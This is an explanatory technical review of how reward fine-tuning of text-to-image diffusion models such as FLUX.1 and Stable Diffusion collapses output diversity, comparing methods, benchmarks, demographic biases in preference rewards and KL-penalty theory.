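A human-preference score depends on the whole picture, not only its objects or letters, so it should leave fewer gaps for training to exploit. But training on it can also push every picture towards the same look. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in FLUX.1 [dev], with HPS-v2.1, a preference model built on CLIP, as the reward. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as a single face or one glossy style.

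### Prompts that ask for variety

Diversity measures usually compare images generated from one prompt with different seeds. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, DivGenBench, instead mostly tests whether images differ when prompts explicitly ask for different things. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four aspects of a picture. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues call it the first benchmark for preference mode collapse.

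| Aspect | What the prompts vary | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Facial identity | 3 ages, 6 ethnicities, 2 genders, 40 facial features | A portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows |
| Artistic style | 27 styles of painting | A fire hydrant in the Rococo style |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | Three boats on a white background |
| Photographic tone | 18 descriptions of saturation, contrast and brightness | Ten children on a couch, dimly lit |

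The identity score uses a face-recognition network to turn each face into a vector, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. Lower is better because it means the faces differ more.

Style coverage compares the generated pictures with a collection of real paintings. For each picture, the researchers find the painting with the closest style features, then count how many different paintings turn up. More pictures would turn up more paintings, so they estimate s, the number that an endless supply would reach. The score is

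ASC = s(generated) / s(real)

where s(real) is the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. Suppose 800 generated pictures match 346 different paintings. If all the paintings within reach are equally likely to turn up, there are about 400 of them. If 800 real paintings match about 660 others, about 2,000 are within reach, and the score is 400/2,000 = 0.2.

For layout, the model makes several images from each prompt. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the researchers pair the boxes in two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The similarity of the two layouts is the sum of the overlaps divided by the number of boxes in the image with more boxes, and the layout score is 1 minus the average similarity. Drawing the wrong number of objects can raise this score. If two images each show three boats with overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their similarity is 1.5/3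 = 0.5. If one image also has an unwanted fourth boat, the similarity falls to 1.5/4 = 0.375, which counts as more variety.

The tone score adds up three standard deviations across images:

PVS = std(saturation) + std(brightness) + std(contrast)

Neither the tone score nor style coverage measures whether a picture has the tone or style requested in its prompt. A model that made dim pictures for "neon colours" and bright ones for "dimly lit" could still score well.

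### A higher score and a narrower range

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 [dev] on HPS-v2.1 with four methods. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO compare images within a group and ran for 300 steps. SRPO and the team's own method, D²-Align, modify the reward and follow its gradient, and ran for only 20 steps. Higher is better in every row except face similarity.

| Measure | Pretrained | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
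|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.664 | 1.533 | 1.771 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.930 | 4.866 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.068 | 6.614 | 6.450 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.302 | 0.323 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
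| Face similarity | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.348 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.488 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.259 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO raised the training reward most, from 0.310 to 0.367, and lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three-quarters and its tone score by almost 60%. In the example images, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced nearly the same face for prompts about different people, and kept to one look when prompts specified low-key lighting or black and white. GenEval also fell from 0.663 to 0.517, so the model became worse at composing scenes.

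Two held-out quality scores rose slightly during this collapse. ImageReward went from 1.670 to 1.703, and Q-Align, which rates image quality from 1 to 5, went from 4.922 to 4.969. PickScore hardly changed. A developer who monitored only these three scores would have had no reason to stop the run. Q-Align was a poor monitor in any case, because the pretrained model already scored close to the maximum. The aesthetic score fell, as did the CLIP score and GenEval, which both measure how well an image matches its prompt. Monitoring these held-out scores could have revealed a problem.

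Human evaluators also noticed the collapse. Twenty of them looked at 80 sets of images and picked the model that best showed the requested variety. With five models to choose from, random choices would give each one 20%. For tone, evaluators chose the pretrained model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the pretrained model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

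These results do not show how Flow-GRPO performs with a well-chosen KL penalty. Chen and colleagues took Flow-GRPO's settings from a configuration that was stable for PickScore, and they do not include a penalty weight when describing those settings.

### Other teams' runs with DanceGRPO

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), developed at about the same time as Flow-GRPO, also adds noise to the flow sampler. All the images in a group start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise added later. The method has no KL penalty by default because the penalty made little difference in the team's tests.

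Chen and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 [dev] on HPS-v2.1 with DanceGRPO and reported GenEval scores. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), who developed SRPO, did the same in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*.

| Team | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 0.304 → 0.372 | 0.659 → 0.561 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.289 → 0.297 | 0.678 → 0.585 |
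| Chen and colleagues | 0.310 → 0.361 | 0.663 → 0.522 |

GenEval scores fell by 0.09 to 0.14 in all three runs. The size of the reward gain predicted the GenEval loss poorly, since the second run lost almost as much as the first despite a much smaller gain in HPS-v2.1. In a fourth comparison, from *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025), ImageReward again rose, from 1.040 to 1.233, while the CLIP score and UnifiedReward fell.

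The same reward improved an older model. When Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1, its GenEval score rose from 0.421 to 0.521. The reward helped this weaker model but harmed FLUX.1, a pattern also seen with the two sizes of Janus-Pro.

Xue and colleagues describe the images from training on HPS-v2.1 alone as "oily". Their remedy adds the CLIP score as another reward. The two scores have different scales, so they normalise each one within the group and add the resulting advantages:

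Aᵢ = (hᵢ − mean(h)) / std(h) + (cᵢ − mean(c)) / std(c)

where h is the HPS-v2.1 score and c is the CLIP score. With both rewards, HPS-v2.1 reached 0.343 instead of 0.372, but GenEval rose to 0.687, above its pretrained value.

Chen and colleagues also added a CLIP reward, with weaker results. With Flow-GRPO, it raised style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 and tone from 0.168 to 0.316, both still below their pretrained values. With DanceGRPO, tone and face similarity improved, but style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108, and GenEval reached only 0.581. DanceGRPO's CLIP score was also slightly lower than without the CLIP reward, so training evidently did not optimise the added reward in that run.

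### SRPO scores the difference between two prompts

Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to colour biases in reward models. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. SRPO tries to cancel such biases by scoring each image against two versions of its prompt, one with a desirable phrase added, such as a request for realism, and one with an undesirable phrase. The reward is

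r = f(x)·(C₁ − C₂)

where f(x) is the reward model's feature vector for the image, and C₁ and C₂ are its feature vectors for the two prompts. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, it has no effect on the difference.

The subtraction also cancels much of the reward for matching the original prompt, because both versions contain that prompt. GenEval scores fell from 0.678 to 0.665 in the developers' own test and from 0.663 to 0.623 in the test by Chen and colleagues, which fits this explanation. SRPO can reduce the problem by giving the two scores different weights.

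SRPO also changes how the reward's gradient reaches the model. It adds a known noise sample to a finished image, lets the model remove part of the noise, and subtracts the rest exactly. The reward model therefore scores a nearly clean image even at the noisiest steps, where other reward-gradient methods have to score a blurry prediction.

In the developers' human evaluation, trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts. They judged 29.4% of SRPO's images excellent overall, compared with 5.3% for the pretrained model and 3.7% for DanceGRPO. SRPO's ordinary HPS-v2.1 score was 0.289, the same as before training, while DanceGRPO's had risen to 0.297. The ordinary score therefore did not reflect the improvement annotators saw in SRPO's images, and it rose for DanceGRPO, whose images they liked slightly less than the pretrained model's. The annotators' criteria included realism, which SRPO had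 been trained to increase, so the comparison favors SRPO.

### A learned correction for glossy images

Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on HPS-v2.1's bias towards smooth, glossy images. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the model produced an oily, over-rendered picture that still scored highly. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of the same picture.

This diagnosis is plausible for style and tone. The prompts in DivGenBench ask for particular styles, so a reward that accurately measured how well images matched their prompts would penalise a model that gave every image the same look. The diagnosis doesn't explain a loss of variety between seeds for a single prompt, which even an accurate reward would allow. Some methods address that problem directly. DiverseGRPO, by Liu and colleagues, rewards variety across a set of images and reportedly raises the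 Vendi score by 13% to 18% at the same quality.

D²-Align replaces hand-picked words such as "realistic" with a learned vector b, which shifts the reward model's text embedding e in two directions:

e₊ = normalise(e + b), e₋ = normalise(e − b)

The corrected embedding is

ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋)

with ω = 1.5, and the corrected reward is the cosine similarity between ẽ and the image's embedding. Training has two stages. For 3,000 steps the image generator stays frozen, and b changes so as to raise the corrected reward of the generator's own images. Then b stays fixed, and the generator trains on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

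Without the normalisation, ẽ would be e + 2b, and the correction would add 2·f(x)·b to the reward of every image x. Like an aesthetic predictor's score, this term doesn't depend on the prompt. The first stage optimises a direction to raise the scores of images from the pretrained model, without any reference to gloss, so the extra term may mainly reward images for resembling what that model already made. If so, D²-Align would limit drift partly by keeping the model near its starting point, as a KL penalty does.

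D²-Align raised HPS-v2.1 to 0.343, a smaller gain than Flow-GRPO's, and all four variety scores were slightly or clearly better than the pretrained model's. GenEval still fell, from 0.663 to 0.636. The smaller reward gain does not seem to explain all of the benefit to variety, because Flow-GRPO with the added CLIP reward matched D²-Align on HPS-v2.1 and GenEval but had a style coverage of only 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align.

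The team also ran DanceGRPO with the learned vector, leaving its other settings unchanged. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, tone from 0.259 to 0.437 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. However, HPS-v2.1 dropped from 0.361 to 0.319, so most of the reward gain disappeared. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO early might have avoided some of the same damage, but early stopping would not easily explain why style coverage and tone scored higher than in the pretrained model.

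In a separate user study with 100 prompts, 20 people chose D²-Align's image as the best of five 48.2% of the time. The same team designed the benchmark, developed the winning method and retrained its competitors, so the ranking of methods needs independent confirmation. Other groups have confirmed the GenEval losses but not the variety scores.

### Age, gender and race

DivGenBench's portrait prompts specify age, ethnicity and gender, but Chen and colleagues did not classify the people in the resulting images. The rise in face similarity could mean that the model ignored these requests, or that it gave people of different ages and ethnicities similar features. No one appears to have published a measurement of demographic change in FLUX.1 after preference training.

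The closest evidence comes from smaller models. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used DRaFT to train a diffusion model that makes only faces, with PickScore as the reward. They generated 1,000 images from the same seeds before and after training, then ran a classifier for perceived age, gender and race. Faces tended to become younger and more female, and non-white faces often became white. Random classifier errors are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. But training also removed artefacts, and smoother skin could make a face look younger to the classifier.

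The team also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp. They generated 5,000 images after each of three training epochs and used another network to predict how attractive the faces were. The average prediction trended upwards.

A test of the reward models suggests why. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face images along 40 attributes, such as hair colour and age, and scored the results with each model. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64), but its correlation with ImageReward's scores was much weaker (0.30). The editing tool may have changed other features along with attractiveness, so these correlations do not isolate its effect.

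Other experiments keep the model's weights fixed and adjust each image's starting noise to raise its reward. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", Mannering and colleagues raised the HPSv2.1 score of PixArt-α from 0.284 to 0.348. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the reward increased as the images moved away from the prompt. In another test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

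Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same technique with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". They searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, then optimised that noise for a reward. The table shows the share of non-White subjects whom their classifier labelled White after optimisation, averaged over three image models.

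| Reward | Non-White subjects who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

The starting noise was unusual, so some of these changes could be the model returning to the people it draws by default. But when the researchers minimised the reward instead, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the reward itself favoured the change. The direction of gender change was less consistent across studies. Optimising ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects male, while Mannering and colleagues found the opposite pattern with HPSv2.1.

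These percentages come from optimising the noise for each image separately, so they are not estimates of what fine-tuning would do, because fine-tuning changes one set of weights for all prompts. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examines how preference tuning affects gender and ethnicity bias, but in video models. A direct test for text-to-image models would generate images of people from prompts that don't specify age, gender or race, using the same seeds before and after fine-tuning.

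## Comparing drift at equal reward

Many comparisons in the earlier cases are hard to interpret because one model had gained more reward than the other. In an October 2026 preprint, Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in several ways and compared the models at the same score. They wanted to know whether a penalty on the generated images preserves more variety than the usual KL penalty, which acts on the denoising process.

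### What the usual penalty controls

As described earlier, the KL penalty is in practice an average squared difference in velocity:

E‖v(xₜ, t, c) − v₀(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where v belongs to the fine-tuned model and v₀ to the pretrained one. If every sampling step is a Gaussian draw and each noise level has the right weight, this equals the KL divergence between the two models' sampling paths, from the initial noise to the finished image. The path divergence splits into two parts:

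KL(paths) = KL(images) + E[ KL(paths that end in the same image) ]

Neither part can be negative, so the path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the images. The last term measures only differences in how the models produce a picture, so a model that made exactly the same pictures as before through different denoising paths would still incur a penalty.

The last term is zero at the optimum. Because the reward depends only on the finished image, the optimal model changes how often each image appears but not the relative probabilities of the denoising paths that lead to it. Training can reach this optimum only under the conditions described earlier, such as a memoryless noise schedule.

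The link is weaker still in the fast methods that need no step probabilities. Passaro and colleagues build on one of these, RAM, which Bergmeister and colleagues introduced in 2026. RAM takes a finished image x₀ from the model, adds noise ε to it, and trains the velocity towards the target

v + β·(v₀ − v) + k·A·(ε − x₀ − v_old)

Here A is the image's advantage, k is a constant, and v_old is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model. The last term trains the model to reproduce the image when A is positive and pushes the model away from the image when A is negative. The middle term is the velocity penalty. RAM's weighting of the noise levels is a practical choice, so the penalty no longer equals the path divergence. RAM's β is also on a different scale from Flow-GRPO's.

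### Turning a distance into a reward for each image

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty, mainly for stability, and add a distance D(p) between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' images. Training then maximises

E[r] − λ·D(p) − β·KL

where λ sets the weight of the distance. The difficulty is that a distance describes a whole set of images, while a policy gradient needs a number for each one.

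Their solution is to ask how the distance would change if the model made a particular image a slightly more often. Replace a small fraction ε of the model's output with copies of a, and measure the slope of the distance at ε = 0. If the slope is negative, more images like a would bring the model closer to the pretrained one, so a deserves a bonus. The bonus is the slope with its sign reversed:

r_D(a) = −(d/dε) D( (1 − ε)·p + ε·a )

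Passaro and colleagues prove that a policy gradient with the reward r + λ·r_D follows the gradient of E[r] − λ·D(p). They call bonuses like r_D distributional functional rewards (DFR). The bonus depends on what else the model currently generates, so training has to re-estimate it at every step. The method never passes a gradient through the distance D or an image encoder, so it also works with rewards such as object counts.

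### The kernel version

Their main version uses a kernel distance on Stable Diffusion's own compressed images. Let ρ(x, y) = ‖x − y‖^1.75, let x and x′ be images from the fine-tuned model, and let y and y′ be images from the pretrained one. The distance is

D = E[ρ(x, y)] − ½·E[ρ(x, x′)] − ½·E[ρ(y, y′)]

which is a squared MMD with a particular kernel. To find the bonus, again replace a fraction ε of the fine-tuned model's images with a:

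- E[ρ(x, y)] contains one image from the fine-tuned model, so its slope is E[ρ(a, y)] plus a constant.
- E[ρ(x, x′)] contains two, and either could be the replaced one. Its slope is therefore 2·E[ρ(a, x′)] plus a constant, and the factor ½ cancels the 2.
- E[ρ(y, y′)] contains none, so it doesn't change.

Adding these up and reversing the sign gives

r_D(a) = E[ρ(a, x′)] − E[ρ(a, y)]

plus a constant that is the same for every image and disappears when training subtracts the group average. The first term pushes an image away from the model's other outputs, and the second pulls it towards the pretrained model's images.

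Suppose the pretrained model draws zebras facing left and right equally often, but 90% of the fine-tuned model's zebras face left. Let ρ be 0 between zebras facing the same way, 1 between zebras facing opposite ways, and 2 between any zebra and a badly distorted picture.

| Image | Average ρ to the model's images | Average ρ to pretrained images | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra facing left | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
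| Zebra facing right | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Distorted picture | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bonus favours the direction that has become rare. Without the pull towards pretrained images, the distorted picture would get the largest bonus because it is unlike everything else. The pull cancels this advantage, and the bonus for distorted pictures would turn negative as soon as the model began to make them.

Training estimates the averages from small samples, comparing each image with the other 23 in its group and with eight pretrained images for the same prompt. With an exponent of 2, the distance would depend only on the two models' average images, so it would not detect a collapse around an unchanged average. With an exponent of 1.75, it also depends on the spread, though less strongly than it would with a lower exponent.

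The bonus is particularly useful with a pass/fail reward. Once all 24 images in a group pass, their task advantages are zero, so the task reward no longer distinguishes a varied group from 24 copies of one image, but the distributional bonus still does.

### Fréchet and DreamSim versions

Passaro and colleagues derive two more bonuses in the same way. For a single feature f, the one based on the Fréchet distance is

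r_D(f) = −2·(μ − μ₀)·f − (1 − σ₀/σ)·(f − μ)²

If the model's standard deviation σ has fallen to half the pretrained value σ₀, the second term becomes +(f − μ)², which rewards images far from the average. If σ has grown too large, the same term penalises them. The team calculates the covariance within prompts to avoid the pooling problem described earlier. This version needs three image encoders and 28,800 reference images.

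The DreamSim version rewards each image for its average perceptual distance from the others in its group. This only pushes the images apart, so it should increase variety most but do less to keep the model near its starting point.

### Results at a GenEval score of 0.95

The comparison uses the first checkpoint at which each run reaches the threshold, with 64 images per prompt. RAM and DFR have three training seeds each, and the other methods have one checkpoint each. The AWM, RSM and DiffusionNFT checkpoints come from the team's own single runs, and the Flow-GRPO checkpoint is the one its developers released. FID and DINOv2 FD measure distance from the pretrained model's images, and diversity is measured with DreamSim. The ± values are standard deviations over seeds.

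| Model | Runs | FID | DINOv2 FD | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | – | – | 0.302 |
| AWM | 1 | 159 | 1,412 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 144 | 1,352 | 0.109 |
| RSM (at 0.94) | 1 | 133 | 1,271 | 0.142 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 114 | 1,019 | 0.155 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 3 | 133 ± 16 | 1,211 ± 116 | 0.163 ± 0.021 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 3 | 117 ± 2 | 1,078 ± 34 | 0.170 ± 0.009 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 3 | 113 ± 3 | 1,030 ± 11 | 0.184 ± 0.006 |
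| DFR, kernel | 3 | 111 ± 4 | 990 ± 27 | 0.200 ± 0.015 |
| DFR, Fréchet | 3 | 111 ± 2 | 980 ± 20 | 0.199 ± 0.003 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 3 | 115 ± 2 | 1,034 ± 37 | 0.218 ± 0.007 |

All three DFR versions use β = 2, so comparing them with RAM at β = 2 isolates the effect of the bonus. Diversity rises from 0.170 to between 0.199 and 0.218, depending on the version. For a developer, the fairer comparison is with the best KL-only setting, β = 3, which has a diversity of 0.184. The DreamSim version scores 0.034 higher than that, a difference several times the spread between runs. The kernel version scores 0.016 higher, which is about its own standard deviation, so three runs are weak evidence of an improvement.

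The bonuses changed the distance from the pretrained model much less. The DFR models, RAM with β = 3 and Flow-GRPO all have FIDs between 111 and 115, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. When distance is measured with DINOv2 features, the kernel and Fréchet versions show a somewhat clearer reduction. DFR's advantage over Flow-GRPO is therefore mostly in variety. That comparison is uncertain because the released Flow-GRPO model may not be the first checkpoint that reached 0.95, and further training may have reduced its variety.

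Even the new variants lose a lot of the pretrained model's diversity. The DreamSim version loses 28% and the other two about 34%, compared with 39% for the best KL-only setting and 49% for Flow-GRPO. To find out how much of this loss comes from the necessary removal of failing images, one could generate images with the pretrained model, keep only those that pass, and measure their diversity. That filtered set has a perfect score and is as close to the pretrained distribution as any set with a perfect score can be. Passaro and colleagues do not report this measurement.

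Percentage reductions in FID are also hard to interpret because the comparison has no same-model baseline. A fall from 137 to 121 is a 12% reduction, but if sampling noise accounted for 80 points of each score, the part due to fine-tuning would have fallen from 57 to 41, or by 28%.

On the unrelated DrawBench prompts, diversity is 0.274 for the pretrained model, 0.189 for Flow-GRPO, 0.214 for RAM with β = 3, and 0.224 to 0.233 for the DFR versions. Most of the loss in diversity relative to the pretrained model counts as drift.

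### Why a larger β is not enough

Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler remedy, makes training fail before it restores the lost variety. At β = 4, no RAM setting reached 0.95 on all three seeds. Every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then got worse.

As the target reward rises, fewer KL-only settings reach it reliably. At a GenEval score of 0.96, β = 2 was the only KL-only setting that succeeded on every seed, with a diversity of 0.174. All three DFR versions also reached 0.96, with diversity between 0.193 and 0.225. The paper's headline diversity gain of up to 29% comes from this comparison. At 0.95, the largest gain over the best KL-only setting is 18%.

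Adding more task rewards did not reduce drift either. A released DiffusionNFT model trained on GenEval plus PickScore and other preference rewards reached an ImageReward of 1.48, compared with 1.23 for the version trained on GenEval alone. Its diversity was slightly lower (0.102 versus 0.109), and its DINOv2 FD was higher.

### Results on spelling

For the spelling task, Passaro and colleagues compared models at a score of 0.96. Again, the values are averages over three seeds.

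| Model | FID | Diversity, spelling prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 0.258 | 0.274 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 219 ± 24 | 0.128 | 0.245 |
| RAM, β = 5 | 137 ± 5 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| DFR, kernel, β = 4 | 125 ± 1 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| DFR, Fréchet, β = 4 | 121 ± 5 | 0.213 | 0.255 |
| DFR, DreamSim, β = 5 | 136 ± 5 | 0.224 | 0.281 |

The results match the design of the bonuses. The DreamSim version, which only pushes images apart, has the most variety but about the same FID as RAM with β = 5. The other two versions stay closer to the pretrained model but slow learning. At β = 5 they no longer reached 0.96 on every seed, so the team ran them at β = 4.

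RAM with β = 6, a KL-only run, narrowly missed the threshold with an average score of 0.95. Its FID of 122 was almost the same as the Fréchet version's, but its diversity was lower, at 0.192. A developer who can accept one point less on spelling could therefore use a larger β to get about the same reduction in distance, but with less variety.

The bonuses add at most 9% to the time per training step. Reaching a given score takes more steps than with RAM at the same β, so the total training time is similar to when β is raised. The paper describes DFR as 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, but that figure combines the team's timings with a speedup that RAM's developers reported.

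These are one team's results for its own method, on two tasks and one base model, without human judgements of the images. The method adds a coefficient to tune, λ, and the team used a different value for each task. Because the method is designed to keep outputs close to the pretrained model's images, it preserves that model's biases along with its variety.

### Anchoring the model to data

The usual penalty has another weakness, which would remain even if one could compute it exactly for finished images. KL(p‖p₀) is an average over the fine-tuned model's own images, and it penalizes lost variety only lightly. If the model keeps only a share s of the pretrained distribution, with the relative frequencies inside that share unchanged, the divergence is ln(1/s). This is 0.69 nats if the model loses half of the distribution and 4.6 nats if it loses 99%. With β = 0.04 and a reward between 0 and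 1, a reward gain of 0.18 would offset the penalty for losing 99%.

The forward KL divergence, KL(p₀‖p), averages over the reference images instead. It becomes infinite if the model can no longer produce some of them. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) bases its method, DDRL, on this divergence. Minimising it amounts to minimising the ordinary diffusion loss on the reference images, so DDRL combines reward training with continued pretraining. The reference images can be real or generated in advance by the pretrained model, much as in DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss.

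Ye and colleagues also doubt that the pretrained model is a reliable reference once fine-tuning has moved far from natural images. It was trained on few unnatural images, so its predictions for them may be poor, and a small difference from a poor prediction means little. In one of their video experiments, unrealistic noise textures appeared late in training even though the KL coefficient was much larger and the divergence was stable.

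*ARMOR* (2026) found a related asymmetry in language models that were starting to over-optimise. A larger penalty sharply reduced KL(p‖p₀), which it targets directly, but KL(p₀‖p) fell much more slowly. The models kept to outputs that were likely under p₀ but still covered less of its range.

The NVIDIA team's experiments used more than a million GPU hours, mostly on Cosmos2.5 video models with 2 and 14 billion parameters. In double-blind votes, people preferred DDRL's output to that of competing methods. For images, the team tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the spelling reward and reported human preferences and reward scores. Passaro and colleagues cite DDRL but did not include it in their comparison, so its diversity at equal reward is unknown.

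DDRL limits output shift when its data consists of images from the pretrained model. If the data consists of real photographs, DDRL pulls the model towards them, which may improve realism while increasing the distance from the pretrained model.

### Rewarding variety directly

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, explain why the ordinary penalty fades during training. Its gradient is

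−β·E[ ∇log p · log(p/p₀) ]

averaged over the model's own images. Suppose a kind of picture that used to be common now appears once in 10,000 images. With 24 images per prompt, it turns up in about one group in 417, and in all the others the penalty gives no direct signal to bring it back. DDRL avoids this because the reference images still contain the lost kind. DFR avoids it only partly, since its bonus can favour images that resemble the lost ones but still applies only to images the model makes.

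Their method is called DRIFT, an acronym that has nothing to do with drift in the sense of an unwanted shift. It changes training in three places:

- It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a compact half of them, leaving out outliers.
- It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, more strongly early in denoising, when the overall composition takes shape.
- It rewards each image for differing from the others in its group.

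GARDO, by He and colleagues, also favours unusual images, provided that their quality is high.

DRIFT gives a diversity reward at each denoising step, equal to the change in the image's diversity d, which is γ·d(xₜ₋₁) − d(xₜ). Over the T steps, all the terms cancel except those for the initial noise and the finished image. Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the initial noise to zero, which leaves γᵀ·d(x₀), a bonus for the diversity of the finished image.

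Liu and colleagues present this construction, called potential-based reward shaping, as a way to add the bonus without changing which policy is best. But the standard guarantee holds only if the leftover amount is the same for every final state, and here it is larger for more unusual images. The bonus can therefore change the best policy, and it is more useful if it does. If the best policy without the bonus produced the same image for every seed, a bonus that left that policy the best could only delay the collapse.

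Liu and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, DRIFT gives 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at the same reward, and 14% to 56% more reward at the same diversity. With ranges this wide, the benefit must depend heavily on the reward and the competing method. Passaro and colleagues show that DRIFT's diversity reward is the same as their DreamSim bonus, apart from clipping and scaling. Their DreamSim results are therefore a partial test of that reward by another team, using rule-based rewards and none of DRIFT's changes to sampling and prompts.

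### Does KL-regularised training itself favour collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that diversity collapse is often a natural consequence of optimising the objective correctly, whereas the remedies above all treat it as something a better penalty could prevent. The reward, the pretrained model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define a target distribution. If that target is narrow, a perfect optimiser will produce a narrow model.

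They also dispute the common belief that forward KL protects variety while the ordinary, reverse KL destroys it. The reverse penalty leads to the exponential tilt. For the forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

q(x) = β·p₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the pretrained model makes two kinds of image equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The table shows how often the lower-scoring kind appears at each optimum.

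| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

A weak penalty concentrates both targets on the higher-scoring kind, as GX-Chen and colleagues claim, though it concentrates the forward target far less. When the two rewards are equal, both targets keep the pretrained proportions, so a kind that was rare before fine-tuning stays rare, however good it is. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, defines a new target with several modes. For images, a target that gave every passing picture the same probability would go too far, because the pretrained distribution also keeps the pictures natural.

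*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a reply. It cites the paper but, as described earlier, attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so common outcomes earn less. Without a KL penalty, the model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and adding one moves it towards the pretrained model. An image's probability is intractable, so an image model would need a substitute, such as the number of similar images in the group. Dividing the reward by that number would closely resemble using a diversity reward.

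*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the pretrained model can produce every outcome, the optimum under a KL penalty gives each one a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The 0.005% probability in the table satisfies that theorem, but a user who generated a thousand images would probably never see the lower-scoring kind. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a more practical example with 100 possible actions, including two separate groups that earn equal rewards. GRPO kept both groups with every KL coefficient above zero. This fits the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues, because the rewards were equal and the pretrained model already covered both groups.

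The dispute is therefore mostly about which conditions hold in practice. On preference scores, images often differ only slightly in reward, so a weak penalty defines a narrow target distribution. On GenEval, the ideal optimum keeps the variety of passing images, so the large losses of variety are probably due more to imperfect optimisation than to the target.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a weak drift penalty can cause collapse even with a pass/fail reward. A real model may be unable to represent the optimal distribution, so training can only reach the distributions that the model can represent. Suppose one available model passes 95% of the time and keeps its variety, with a drift of 0.29 nats, while another passes 99% of the time by repeating one kind of image, with a drift of 4.5 nats. With a penalty weight β of 0.04, the varied model has the higher objective,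 0.94 compared with 0.81. Below a β of about 0.01, the repetitive model has the higher objective because its four extra points of reward outweigh its larger penalty. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction about language models, but the argument applies to any model that cannot match its target exactly.

An October 2026 paper on language models, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), proposes a penalty aimed at this problem. It separates the loss of wrong answers, which is the purpose of training, from the loss of variety among correct ones. Its conditional KL penalty compares the trained and original models only on their correct answers:

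KL(p⁺‖p₀⁺)

where the plus sign marks a distribution restricted to correct answers. On mathematics problems, this gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. On GenEval, the same idea would compare only the images that pass, so a model could stop making failed images at no cost but would pay for repeating one successful composition.

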